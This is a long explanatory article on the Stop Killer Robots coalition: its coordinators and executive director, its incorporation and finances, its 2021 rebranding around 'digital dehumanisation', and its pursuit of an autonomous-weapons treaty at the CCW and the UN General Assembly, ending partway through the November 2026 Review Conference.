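# Nicole van Rooijen and the 2021 rebranding of Stop Killer Robots

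## Who has led Stop Killer Robots, and how did it become an independent organisation?

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that campaigns for a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons systems. It formed in October 2012 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and launched publicly in April 2013. It took its present name and brand in October 2021, when Richard Moyes of the British organisation Article 36 was its coordinator. Nicole van Rooijen became Executive Director in January 2025, so she did not lead the rebranding.

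An autonomous weapons system, which campaigners call a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. At the public launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) spoke of potential future weapons, and the coalition wanted a "preemptive and comprehensive ban" on them. The coalition now asks for a treaty that would forbid some systems and regulate others. It bases this demand on meaningful human control, which means that a person understands, decides on and answers for each use of force. According to Article 36, Moyes promoted the phrase as an organising term for the debate.

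Most of that debate has taken place in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. A working group, the Group of Governmental Experts, does the detailed work, and a periodic Review Conference can open negotiations on a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or a protocol to one. But decisions require consensus, so any one state can block them. In November 2026 the talks again ended without a mandate to negotiate. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia had blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries would keep talking until 2028.

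### Coordinators from member organisations

The coalition began with an invitation from Human Rights Watch to a handful of other groups. Seven organisations met in New York on 19 October 2012, according to Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, and nine formed the first Steering Committee, the group of member organisations that governs the coalition. Several had worked on campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, and they copied those coalitions' structure.

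Mary Wareham, advocacy director of the arms division at Human Rights Watch, became coordinator. In *Passing the Baton*, she recalled starting without funds, staff or a website, while media pundits derided the campaign's name. Her employer formally held the role. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018) lists Human Rights Watch as coordinator and Wareham as the person who did the work. The campaign ran this way for more than five years before its first full-time staff member joined in June 2018, according to the Stop Killer Robots staff page.

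Wareham stepped down in March 2021. She wrote that the pandemic had hastened her long-planned return to New Zealand, her home country. She continued to work at Human Rights Watch, which kept its seat on the committee.

In 2021 Moyes, a co-founder of Article 36, took over as coordinator. Like his predecessor, he worked for a member organisation. The campaign did not create an executive directorship or become a separate legal body at that point. Its staff did take on a larger role. In its annual report for 2020, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots described a move towards "one voice, many faces", in which three managers (for members, for governments and for the media) would take on more of the direct leadership under Article 36's guidance. The team grew to eight during 2021, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2021*. Moyes was in post for the October 2021 rebranding and for the failure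 of the CCW talks that December, when Amnesty International UK quoted him as coordinator.

Moyes left the role in January 2024. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* mentions his departure in one sentence, without giving a reason. Article 36, where he is still a director, gives no reason in its biography of him either.

A dispute over a dismissal had become public a few weeks earlier. In October 2023 the campaign gave notice to Ousman Noor, its government relations manager. Poulson (2023), in *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots fired its government relations manager*, reported Noor's claim that he lost his job for condemning Israel's attacks on civilians in Gaza, and that the campaign's relationship with Austria, then its main partner at the UN General Assembly, played a part. The campaign denied that it had dismissed anyone for expressing views on the conflict. By Noor's account, the notice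 cited personal communications to "key organisational stakeholders" on a sensitive political issue. Poulson, who disclosed that he ran a member organisation, was writing about two months before Moyes stepped down. His article is evidence of a quarrel in the autumn of 2023, but not of why the coordinator left.

For the next year there was no coordinator, and members of the Steering Committee coordinated the staff themselves. The committee's chair, Maria Pia Devoto, signed the opening message of Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2024*, which covers April 2024 to March 2025. Van Rooijen joined from the International Committee of the Red Cross towards the end of that period. The coalition announced her appointment in *Introducing our new Executive Director*, calling it the start of "a new era for our campaign".

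### Who held the money and the contracts

Under the coordinators, the campaign was not a registered entity, so other organisations had to hold its money and contracts. Mines Action Canada, a co-founder and registered Canadian non-profit, did this as the campaign's fiscal sponsor and also supplied its treasurer. Human Rights Watch had a similar but smaller role, sponsoring the campaign's charitable giving programme.

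Most of the campaign's income came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation, a Geneva umbrella foundation that passes on money from donors. In its 2020 report, the campaign attributed these gifts to an anonymous group of private donors based in Geneva. Foundations provided $1.13 million of the campaign's $1.16 million total income in the year to March 2021, while individual donations came to less than $700. A private Japanese donor, United Peace International, later gave money for outreach and advocacy.

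So money typically went from a private donor to a foundation in Geneva, then to a treasurer in Canada, and then to staff directed by a coordinator in Britain. The Steering Committee oversaw them all. When Stop Killer Robots (2023) advertised for new committee members, it described the committee as the campaign's governance board. It said that members met online once a month and in person at an annual strategy retreat, and that each had to join a subcommittee on finance, human resources or diversity. The committee also approves new member organisations under Stop Killer Robots' *Membership Procedures* (2021).

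This was a cheap way to start a campaign, and it put experienced people in charge, but it also made the leadership depend on what a member organisation could spare. After Moyes left, nobody took over for a year.

### The job the committee advertised in 2024

Applications for the new post closed on 6 September 2024. Stop Killer Robots' *Job Description* (2024) describes a full-time position, preferably in Geneva, on a one-year contract that could be extended. Van Rooijen still held the post in October 2026.

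The director's first duty was fundraising, which meant finding new donors, writing proposals and maintaining enough cash flow to run the organisation. The director would also be the coalition's "primary spokesperson" and acknowledged public face. This contrasts with the "many faces" of 2021, although the same passage also requires the director to ensure that campaigners from different regions and fields speak for the coalition. The director would recruit and manage staff, oversee the budget, develop strategy towards treaty negotiations and "finalize the incorporation" of the campaign as a Swiss non-profit.

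The director reports to the Steering Committee, which has the final say. The committee gives guidance on policy and strategy, takes part in staff appraisals, and remains responsible for membership and small grants. Its finance subcommittee works with the director on the annual budget. The change therefore moved daily leadership and responsibility for fundraising from a member organisation to an employee, while the member organisations continued to govern the campaign.

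The committee's membership also changed that year, though its size stayed at nine. The Association for Aid and Relief Japan and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, both part of the founding group, were no longer members. The new members, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee*, were the Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation, a Nigerian youth organisation, and Protection, a disarmament group based in Egypt and France.

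The reasons for the 2024 changes are poorly documented. In its annual report the coalition wrote only that the year "saw a change in the governance", and listed the new committee. The closest it came to stating a motive was in autumn 2023, when the committee advertised for up to three more members. It wanted organisations from backgrounds with little representation in the campaign, and people with practical experience of human resources, finance, law and fundraising. This explains the search for new members, but not the two departures or the decision to replace a coordinator with an executive director.

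By May 2026, Stop Killer Robots' *Join our Steering Committee* was asking for expertise in digital rights, AI, international law, media and research, and no longer mentioned human resources, finance or fundraising. The change would make sense for a board that now had a secretariat to handle administration. According to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*, Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International had joined by October 2026, bringing the committee to twelve members.

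### From a Canadian sponsor to a Swiss association

The coalition's statements about its legal status look inconsistent at first. Its report for the year to March 2024 described it as "not an independently registered entity", and the job description later in 2024 treated incorporation as unfinished. The next annual report described the campaign as a not-for-profit association registered in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* then dated the incorporation to 2023, earlier than any of these documents would suggest.

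The accounts in that last report largely clear this up. The association was created in 2023 but had no funds, staff or activities in 2024. It began operating in August 2025, when its first financial year as an independent body started. Until then, the campaign, its employees and its money remained with Mines Action Canada. Van Rooijen therefore joined before the association was operating and spent her first months under the old hosting arrangement. The coalition had not expected the association to run independently until the first quarter of 2026, some months later.

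Stop Killer Robots registered in Geneva, where the CCW meets and where the coalitions against nuclear weapons, landmines and cluster munitions also have their operational base. Most of the secretariat's staff still work remotely from other countries. Mines Action Canada gave up its hosting role but remains on the Steering Committee.

### Members, grants and accounts

The number of member organisations rose through each of these changes, but the money the coalition passed on to them did not. Since 2018, its small grants programme has funded members' national, regional and thematic campaigning.

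| Reporting period | Member organisations at the end | Countries | Small grants (US dollars) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April 2021 to March 2022 | 183 | 66 | 417,000 |
| April 2022 to March 2023 | 232 | 70 | 309,200 |
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 253 | 70 | 224,900 |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 274 | 71 | 232,280 |
| January to December 2025 | 301 | 76 | no total given |

Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2022* shows that the largest annual rise, of 49 organisations, came in the year to March 2023, when Moyes was coordinator. The last row overlaps with the one above it by three months because the coalition switched from a reporting year ending in March to the calendar year.

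Membership figures measure breadth of support more than capacity. Membership is free and open to applications from any non-governmental organisation that endorses the call for a treaty and accepts a membership agreement and a code of conduct. A member may be Amnesty International or a local group with a few volunteers. Grants are a better measure of what the coalition could pay for, and they fell by 44 per cent between the first and fourth rows of the table while membership rose by half. The programme had national projects in 28 countries in the first of those years and 26 in the last, so it was spreading less money over a similar number of countries. The coalition has not explained the fall, most of which took place before Moyes left.

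The staff has also shrunk, from eight people in 2021 to five and one communications consultant by October 2026. The five include van Rooijen and the head of policy, Elizabeth Minor, who came from Article 36 in August 2025. The coalition was recruiting a head of government relations and advocacy in Geneva, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*.

The first Swiss accounts cover only August to December 2025, because the association started work in August. They show income of about CHF 1.2 million, of which CHF 721,000 came from donations and CHF 478,000 from grants, and a surplus of about CHF 735,000, or three-fifths of income. Staff costs for the five months were just CHF 106,000. The surplus may mean only that donors paid before the bills arrived, and it will take a complete year's accounts to tell. The previous statement ended on 31 March 2025, so neither covers spending from April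 to July. Comparing the Swiss total with the $1.16 million of 2020–21 would not measure growth, because the period, the currency and the accounting rules have all changed.

The coalition is now legally independent but does not yet have a broad base of donors. It made diversifying its funding the priority for 2025, but most of its money that year still came through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation. By October 2026 it also listed the City of Geneva and the Canton of Geneva among its donors, without saying how much either gives.

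## What changed in the 2021 rebranding, and what does "digital dehumanisation" mean?

With Moyes as coordinator, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots shortened its name to Stop Killer Robots in October 2021, two months before the CCW Review Conference. It launched a new logo, a brand video and a new website with the slogan "Less autonomy. More humanity". In its annual report, the campaign said the brand would present automated harm, digital dehumanisation and autonomy in weapons as "accessible issues" ahead of a crucial period of campaigning.

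### A new look for a younger audience

The campaign hired the digital design agency Fat Beehive, whose case study, *Stop Killer Robots*, describes the old brand as dated, dystopian and aimed only at young men "such as gamers". The campaign wanted to appeal to millennials and Generation Z, who in 2021 ranged from schoolchildren to people of about 40.

Fat Beehive looked at brands popular with this audience, including the second-hand clothing app Depop and the oat-milk maker Oatly. It also drew up profiles of likely visitors, such as a young activist or a tech worker looking for a campaign on ethical AI. The new logo doubles as a round full stop and alludes to the peace symbol. Two typefaces represent a human voice and a robot voice, and warmer photographs of people make the branding less menacing. The case study is good evidence of what the campaign asked for but weaker evidence that the design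 worked, because Fat Beehive was advertising its services and gave no audience figures.

The old name stayed in use. The annual report that announced the new brand still called the organisation the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" in its governance section, and so did the next one. Outsiders also kept using it. SGI-USA's *Launch of exhibition on digital dehumanization* (2023) named the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" as a host of the event. The longer name may have lasted because it plainly describes what the coalition does.

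### How a person becomes a target

The idea of digital dehumanisation, central to the new brand, predated its launch. In *No Dehumanising Tech*, Laura Nolan, a programmer who had resigned from Google over the US military AI project Maven, defined dehumanisation as a failure to acknowledge the humanity of others. In early 2021 Isabelle Jones, the campaign's outreach manager, applied the idea to weapons in *Digital Dehumanisation*, arguing that killer robots would process people rather than see them.

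The campaign formally adopted the idea that spring. Stop Killer Robots' *Demanding the Future We Want* (2021) describes a global meeting on 24 March where more than 180 campaigners said goodbye to Wareham and heard about a new statement of vision and values. In June the campaign held a panel on the subject at RightsCon, an annual conference on technology and human rights. More than 85 people attended, according to Stop Killer Robots' *RightsCon* (2021).

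Digital dehumanisation means reducing people to data and using that data in decisions or actions that harm them. The fullest account is Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation* (2022), an explainer by Catherine Connolly, who managed the coalition's research. An algorithm might give a student an unfair grade, refuse someone a loan, wrongly flag a welfare claim as fraud or lead the police to the wrong suspect. Connolly placed autonomous weapons at the far end of the same scale because the harm is injury or death. She accepted that automated decisions about people are not always a problem, but argued that they increase the risk.

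Police use of facial recognition is an example of digital dehumanisation. A camera records a face, and software converts it into measurements, such as the distance between the eyes. The software compares these with stored records and reports a match if they are close enough. Police then arrest the person. If the match is wrong, an innocent person may go to jail.

An autonomous weapon would go through similar steps with different sensors. It might measure heat, weight or movement and compare the readings with a target profile, a general description of what it should attack. If the readings fit, the weapon fires. No one decides to attack that particular person at that moment, although someone switched the weapon on earlier.

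Facial recognition usually looks for a known individual, whereas a weapon's target profile describes a category. A police officer can check a match before making an arrest, and a court can release a prisoner afterwards. Neither safeguard exists once a weapon has fired, so the weapon is the worse case. But evidence of errors in facial recognition does not show how often a heat or movement sensor would make mistakes.

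The RightsCon speakers focused on how machines sort people. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, said that teaching a machine to tell apples from oranges is unlike teaching it to tell civilians from combatants, and that the result is "very crude stereotyping". The researcher Sarah Shoker gave the example of "military-aged males", a category that has led to boys as young as 15 being counted as combatants. At the March meeting, the lawyer Thompson Chengeta asked whether people would have discussed race if a machine, rather than a white officer, had killed George Floyd, and said he thought they probably would not.

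These examples contain two complaints. The first is that a machine may sort people wrongly or with bias, which better data and sensors might partly correct. The second is that a machine should not decide to kill a person based on data, however accurate. Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, made the second complaint in March 2021 when he said that a computer does not understand the value of a human life.

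### The ban on weapons that target people

If the second complaint is right and processing a person as an object is wrong in itself, greater accuracy cannot make it acceptable, and a treaty has to prohibit it. In her early 2021 article, Jones had already named a ban on using sensors to target people as one of the campaign's three "pillars" for a treaty.

The coalition's research team later set out the whole package. Automated Decision Research's *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023) called for

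- a ban on systems that use sensors to target people directly;
- a ban on systems that nobody can use with meaningful human control;
- duties to keep meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons.

This scheme distinguishes weapons by what their sensors look for. A weapon that detects and attacks tanks could remain legal if its user kept enough control, even though it might kill the people inside, but one that detects and attacks soldiers on foot would be illegal even with that control.

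In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, the German political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer argue that campaigners should put human dignity first instead of reusing the argument that worked against landmines, which was that mines cannot distinguish between civilians and soldiers. Applied to autonomous weapons, that argument would make the weapons acceptable once they could tell the difference, whereas the appeal to dignity would still apply if the technology improved.

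The demand has support beyond the coalition. The International Committee of the Red Cross said in 2021 that states should rule out the use of autonomous weapons against people, and Austria and Palestine proposed similar bans at the CCW. In June 2024 Morris Tidball-Binz, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended prohibiting both anti-personnel systems and any autonomous weapon that uses facial recognition. But the chair's draft under discussion in Geneva still did not include the demand in March 2025, and Stop Killer Robots complained about the omission.

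### Taking the idea to the public

The first big public action after the launch was Escape the Scan, a filter for Instagram and Facebook that Stop Killer Robots made with Amnesty International. Users saw a killer robot scanning them through their phone camera and had to move out of its view before time ran out. Amnesty International (2021) announced it on 2 November and put a larger version in a London shopping centre for two weeks. The filter led users to a petition for a new treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Global Action 2021* (2021), a one-page guide to the action, said that policymakers had to "feel that the world is watching".

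The petition collected 17,000 signatures in four weeks and had passed 20,000 by March 2022. Years later, the Stop Killer Robots home page listed more than 300 member organisations but still gave the petition's total as "20,000+", so either signatures had almost stopped or nobody had updated the page.

In May 2022 the coalition released *Immoral Code*, a short documentary about whether a machine could ever know when it is acceptable to take a life. By the end of the reporting year, Stop Killer Robots counted screenings in more than 20 countries and over 150,000 views on YouTube. Three years after the release, the coalition showed the film to campaigners and diplomats in New York before UN consultations.

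A social media campaign called Digital Dehumanisation followed in November 2022. Stop Killer Robots' *Digital Dehumanisation* page collects the campaign's interviews and artwork, including a comic strip about privacy at home and an interview with a synthetic actor in which AI generated both the questions and the answers. In February 2023, about 70 campaigners from 29 countries discussed the theme at a conference in Costa Rica. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* (2023) described it as their first global in-person conference since the pandemic.

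The exhibition *Automated by Design* opened in New York on 13 October 2023, during the UN General Assembly. The creative studio Identity 2.0 made it, with support from Amnesty International and Soka Gakkai International. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Exhibition launch* (2023), the exhibition was meant to help the public and politicians see autonomous weapons as relevant to their own families and communities. It travelled to Vienna in April 2024 for a civil society forum with 180 registered participants.

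Most of these figures measure how many people signed, watched or registered. They do not show that any government changed its position. The petition failed in its immediate aim of getting negotiations started at the December 2021 Review Conference. The coalition wrote that its Digital Dehumanisation campaign had succeeded in "changing the landscape" of conversations about killer robots, but it offered no measurement.

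A smaller case from Paraguay comes closer to evidence of a political effect. In 2025 the member organisation TEDIC turned its office in Asunción into an exhibition on AI and automated violence, which more than 200 people attended. The coalition says this and related events persuaded one more Paraguayan parliamentarian to sign its pledge to support a treaty.

The intended audience has also shifted, from the young newcomers of the 2021 design brief towards diplomats and disarmament specialists, who can influence a treaty directly. By March 2023, the coalition had gained more than 10,000 TikTok followers in one year. In 2025 it prioritised LinkedIn, because many in the diplomatic and disarmament community had left X, formerly Twitter.

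### The Youth Network

The coalition's Youth Network is open to people under 30 who do not belong to a member organisation. It had 210 members in 53 countries at the end of 2025, up from 67 members in 2023 and 154 in March 2025. The network is small for a campaign that set out to reach two generations, but its members take part in diplomacy as well as publicity.

In 2024 the Stop Killer Robots Youth Network interviewed young people for a submission to the UN Secretary-General. The *Joint Youth Submission on autonomous weapons systems* called for a total ban on anti-personnel systems, and 14 organisations backed it. Hevelyn, a 24-year-old Brazilian, said that young people should live free from the fear of "being turned into numbers and data". The quotation shows that the coalition's central idea made sense to at least some of the people it wanted to reach. However, the interviews were not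 an opinion poll, and the network chose whom to quote.

A second submission, in 2025, dealt with military AI more generally. In it, the Stop Killer Robots Youth Network called for a ban on targeting by facial recognition and listed the "gamification of violence" among its concerns. That concern seems somewhat inconsistent with the coalition's earlier promotion of Escape the Scan as a game.

The coalition has paid for some young campaigners to attend meetings. Ten from eight countries went to Costa Rica in 2023 with money from a peace prize the campaign won in 2020. Another ten, from nine countries, went to Vienna in April 2024 with help from Soka Gakkai International and Mines Action Canada. In *Talking to the Future*, Lauren Barnard (2026) described joining the coalition's delegation at the Group of Governmental Experts that March.

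Besides its diplomatic work with young people, Stop Killer Robots opened an art contest called Future 2045 in September 2024, with categories for images, audio and text. Giulianna Mangiamarchi, 19, won the visual prize.

### Objections to the name and the message

The 2021 redesign replaced the dystopian look but kept the words "killer robots", which media pundits had mocked from the start. Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, accuse the campaign of "over-securitization". In international relations, securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it demands exceptional measures. Solovyeva and Hynek consider "autonomous weapons systems" the more impartial name, and point out that ten years of campaigning had not produced a ban.

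The lack of a treaty is weak evidence against the name, because a single state can block agreement in the CCW whatever campaigners call the weapons. Solovyeva and Hynek first submitted their article in November 2021, a month after the rebranding, so much of their criticism probably concerns the older campaign. The phrase has also been useful. The international relations blog Duck of Minerva credited Human Rights Watch's first report on the subject with sharpening the "killer robot" frame when people were confusing these weapons with drones.

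The coalition responds by admitting that the name sounds odd and tying it to ordinary life. On its website, it says first that nobody expected such a campaign to be necessary, then brings up passport gates and targeted advertising. Soka Gakkai International (SGI, 2023), whose representative hosted the Digital Dehumanisation videos, said that the series treated the issue as a present-day reality rather than an abstract future problem. The coalition has not kept to this approach consistently. Weeks after the coalition dropped its dystopian branding, Amnesty International was promoting their joint filter as a "terrifying glimpse of the future".

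The wider message is also difficult to use in treaty negotiations. A treaty needs precise definitions, and negotiators cannot tell what to prohibit from a term like "digital dehumanisation", which covers both a refused loan and a lethal attack. The wider message may also draw a weapons campaign into arguments about welfare software or policing, where the campaign has less expertise. By June 2026 the Stop Killer Robots Youth Network's *Statement to informal exchanges on AI MD* (2026) was applying the term to AI systems in Gaza that help people choose targets, which are not autonomous weapons under the coalition's own definition. Van Rooijen takes the broader approach further with what she calls the "pipeline of harm".

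Campaigners reply that the concept's breadth attracts allies. In an article for Stop Killer Robots, Identity 2.0 argued that the concept gives people who campaign on workers' rights, the environment or surveillance a reason to join. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, quotes van Rooijen's view that a "siloed approach" does not help in a fragmented world. Elizabeth Minor, the head of policy, suggested in the same guide that links with other movements could compensate for shrinking resources. The guide is based on interviews with 14 campaigners, so it records what they believe works but does not test whether it does.

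Their better reply is that autonomous weapons may be used outside war. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch expects police forces to use them as well as armies, and human rights law applies in peacetime too, so a campaign that spoke only about war would miss part of the problem. The coalition has also kept its demands to diplomats narrower than its public message. When Stop Killer Robots (2025) addressed the General Assembly's disarmament committee that October, it listed countering digital dehumanisation among its aims, but singled out systems without meaningful human control and systems that target people.

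Nobody yet knows whether the message changes minds. Paul Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, wrote that nobody had tested whether new weapons affect public support for force by dehumanising their targets. In his earlier experiments on US drone strikes, changing the target's race or sex did not increase support. Support was highest among people who learned none of these details, which suggests that knowing more about a target may make the public less willing to approve a strike. That would favour the coalition's use of human stories, but human operators control those drones, so the finding may not apply to autonomous weapons. Lushenko and his colleagues had begun a new experiment comparing decisions by an operator with decisions by a machine, but had not yet reported the results.

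## How has the campaign pursued a treaty since the UN talks stalled in 2021?

In December 2021, a majority of states wanted the CCW's Sixth Review Conference to open negotiations on autonomous weapons, but the conference did not agree to do so. Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible. The expert group went back to discussions and met for ten days in 2022.

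The consensus rule led to this outcome. A state that dislikes a sentence can withhold its agreement until the others change or delete it, so supporters of a treaty must accept a weaker text or get none. The talks also need consensus to continue, which gives objectors more leverage. According to Stop Killer Robots' *The story so far*, a few states used the rule on the last day of the expert group's 2021 meetings to strip the substance from the group's report.

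The US delegation told the Geneva talks that month that it preferred a non-binding code of conduct. Russia has argued that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already covers these weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots suspected self-interest, pointing out that both countries were "already investing heavily" in autonomous weapons. In February 2023 the United States announced a non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which the coalition called "feeble".

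### Building a majority elsewhere

Campaigners concluded that they needed a forum where no state has a veto. Human Rights Watch (2022) gave four reasons why the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty: its members had no common purpose, they decided by consensus, they set no deadlines, and some of them threatened the participation of others. In November 2022, for example, Russia insisted that campaigners leave an informal session, and in May 2023 it asked for the International Committee of the Red Cross to be removed as well.

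By July 2022 Stop Killer Robots was calling the CCW a "failed forum", but it kept going to the meetings. The main military powers took part, and governments were discussing possible rules there in detail, so the campaign pressed for a better text in Geneva while helping to build a majority elsewhere.

The majority first formed at the UN General Assembly, which has 193 members and can decide by vote. In October 2022 the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt delivered a joint statement there for 70 states, calling for internationally agreed rules to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. It was the largest joint statement on the subject by states from different regions at the time.

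Regional meetings added to the number of states calling for a treaty. Costa Rica hosted Latin American and Caribbean governments in February 2023, and 33 states issued the Belén Communiqué, which called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Leaders of 22 countries, including Spain and Portugal, repeated the call at an Ibero-American summit later that year. In September 2023, Caribbean states met in Trinidad and Tobago and went further, declaring that a treaty should prohibit systems designed or used to apply force against people, which is also one of the coalition's central demands. West African states met in Sierra Leone in April 2024 and used the Freetown Communiqué to call for new binding rules.

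Later that month, 144 states and nearly 1,000 delegates attended a conference hosted by Austria in Vienna. It ended with a chair's summary that affirmed a commitment to new international law. A chair writes such a summary without asking every delegation to sign it, so attendance is a better measure of how many governments were interested than of how many would join a treaty.

Governments convened these conferences and adopted the texts. The coalition held its own events alongside them, including a conference in Costa Rica and a civil society forum in Vienna with the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the Austrian Red Cross. Catherine Connolly also made the coalition's case to the Organization of American States in 2023. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set the best-known deadline that year, when he recommended that states conclude a treaty by 2026. He repeated the call in October with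 Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Stop Killer Robots had urged Guterres to back a treaty, but it was one of many contributors to his policy paper.

The coalition also worked through national parliaments. Its Parliamentary Pledge, launched in 2022, is open to any parliamentarian who supports meaningful human control and a treaty. Signatories can question ministers and propose motions, but signing does not commit their governments. In 2024 the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, separately urged its members to address the threat from autonomous weapons.

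### What the General Assembly voted for

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Stop Killer Robots promoted the resolutions under the slogan "Vote Against the Machine". Each resolution goes to the First Committee, where all UN members discuss disarmament, and then to the full Assembly.

| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Votes for in the full Assembly |
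|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164 |

The changes from year to year are a poor measure of support, because they depend partly on which countries were present. In 2023, ten fewer countries voted in the full Assembly than in the committee. In 2024, the number of yes votes rose by five between the committee and the Assembly, and *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the whole increase to five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, that recorded a yes only in the Assembly.

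In the full General Assembly in 2025, Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States cast the six votes against the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China and Türkiye were among the seven that abstained.

None of the resolutions opened negotiations. The first put the subject on the Assembly's agenda and led to a report by Guterres. Human Rights Watch (2024) counted 58 submissions to the report from more than 73 countries, and 33 from the Red Cross and civil society. In 2024 the Assembly arranged consultations in New York. Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that a few states had weakened that resolution, which kept formal work on an instrument inside the CCW. In 2025 the Assembly called on CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiations".

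No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so Russia and the United States could not have stopped a majority from voting to start treaty talks. The states behind the resolutions accepted weaker wording instead. This won large majorities but left the decision to start talks with the body that had failed to make it in 2021.

Ninety-six states took part in the New York consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. They were the first international meeting at UN headquarters devoted to autonomous weapons, and they were open to countries outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that many states called for a treaty and that most of these wanted a strict ban on unpredictable systems. But the consultations were informal and could not begin negotiations. Stop Killer Robots held a side event about the effect of autonomous weapons on human rights.

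### Why the counts of supporters differ

The coalition's research team, Automated Decision Research, keeps a public tracker of what each government has said. By September 2026 it listed 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. Other counts from the same year range from 76 to 163, because they measure different things.

The figure of 130 counts every state that has expressed general support since the monitoring began, whether or not it belongs to the CCW. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) gives a narrower count of 76 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text in Geneva. Of these, 70 belonged to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. The 76 are not all among the 130, since some had not explicitly endorsed a binding instrument.

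The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the Review Conference of November 2026. That figure covers support at one meeting, so it does not show that 32 governments had changed their minds. The highest figure, 163, is the number of countries that voted for the General Assembly's resolution in October 2026. A government can vote for such a resolution to keep the discussion going without wanting a treaty.

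All but the last of these figures come from a coalition that benefits from a high total, although it names the states so that others can check. The totals also give every state equal weight, and the countries most involved in the talks were much more divided than the totals suggest. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the expert group's meeting in March 2026, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not and five had not declared a position.

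### A draft text gains supporters and loses content

In 2023 CCW members asked the expert group to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let them work on possible rules without agreeing that the rules would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and, from 2024, revised a draft known as the rolling text after each round of comments.

In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate from this draft. The number reached 46 by the end of the year. Another 26 joined in March 2026, helped by a statement from the African Group, and four more joined in the final session, which began on 31 August. A few days before that session began, Guterres and Spoljaric said that the group's work formed "an ideal basis" for negotiations.

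That session ended in the early hours of 5 September with an agreed text, but Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts. Human Rights Watch (2026) listed what went:

- references to the design and development of weapons;
- references to ethical considerations;
- references to whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable;
- any mention of international law beyond international humanitarian law, which leaves out human rights law.

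The text still described what an autonomous weapon is, affirmed the need for human control and judgement, and restricted systems that cannot comply with the law. Human Rights Watch considered this enough to start negotiations. The 76 supporting states, however, had endorsed versions from before the cuts.

In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots had already called on the Review Conference to agree to one year of negotiations on a legally binding instrument and rejected any further round of discussions. It also described a way around the consensus rule. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the Secretary-General must ask the other members for their views. If a majority of at least 65 states agrees, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every country. The 70 members ready to negotiate on the draft were enough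 for a majority, but it is easier to support a draft than to vote for a conference over Russian and American objections.

Pro-treaty governments first sought negotiations within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. Løvold (2026) reported the plan in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, written for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

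### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak as an observer, so delegates held the week's discussions informally. In Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the wording of the decision changed as follows:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states supported a one-year deadline.
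2. By Thursday evening, the key words were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft offered a "framework protocol" that would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law, adding rules "where appropriate".
4. During the night, this became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the same instrument without the presumption.
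5. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
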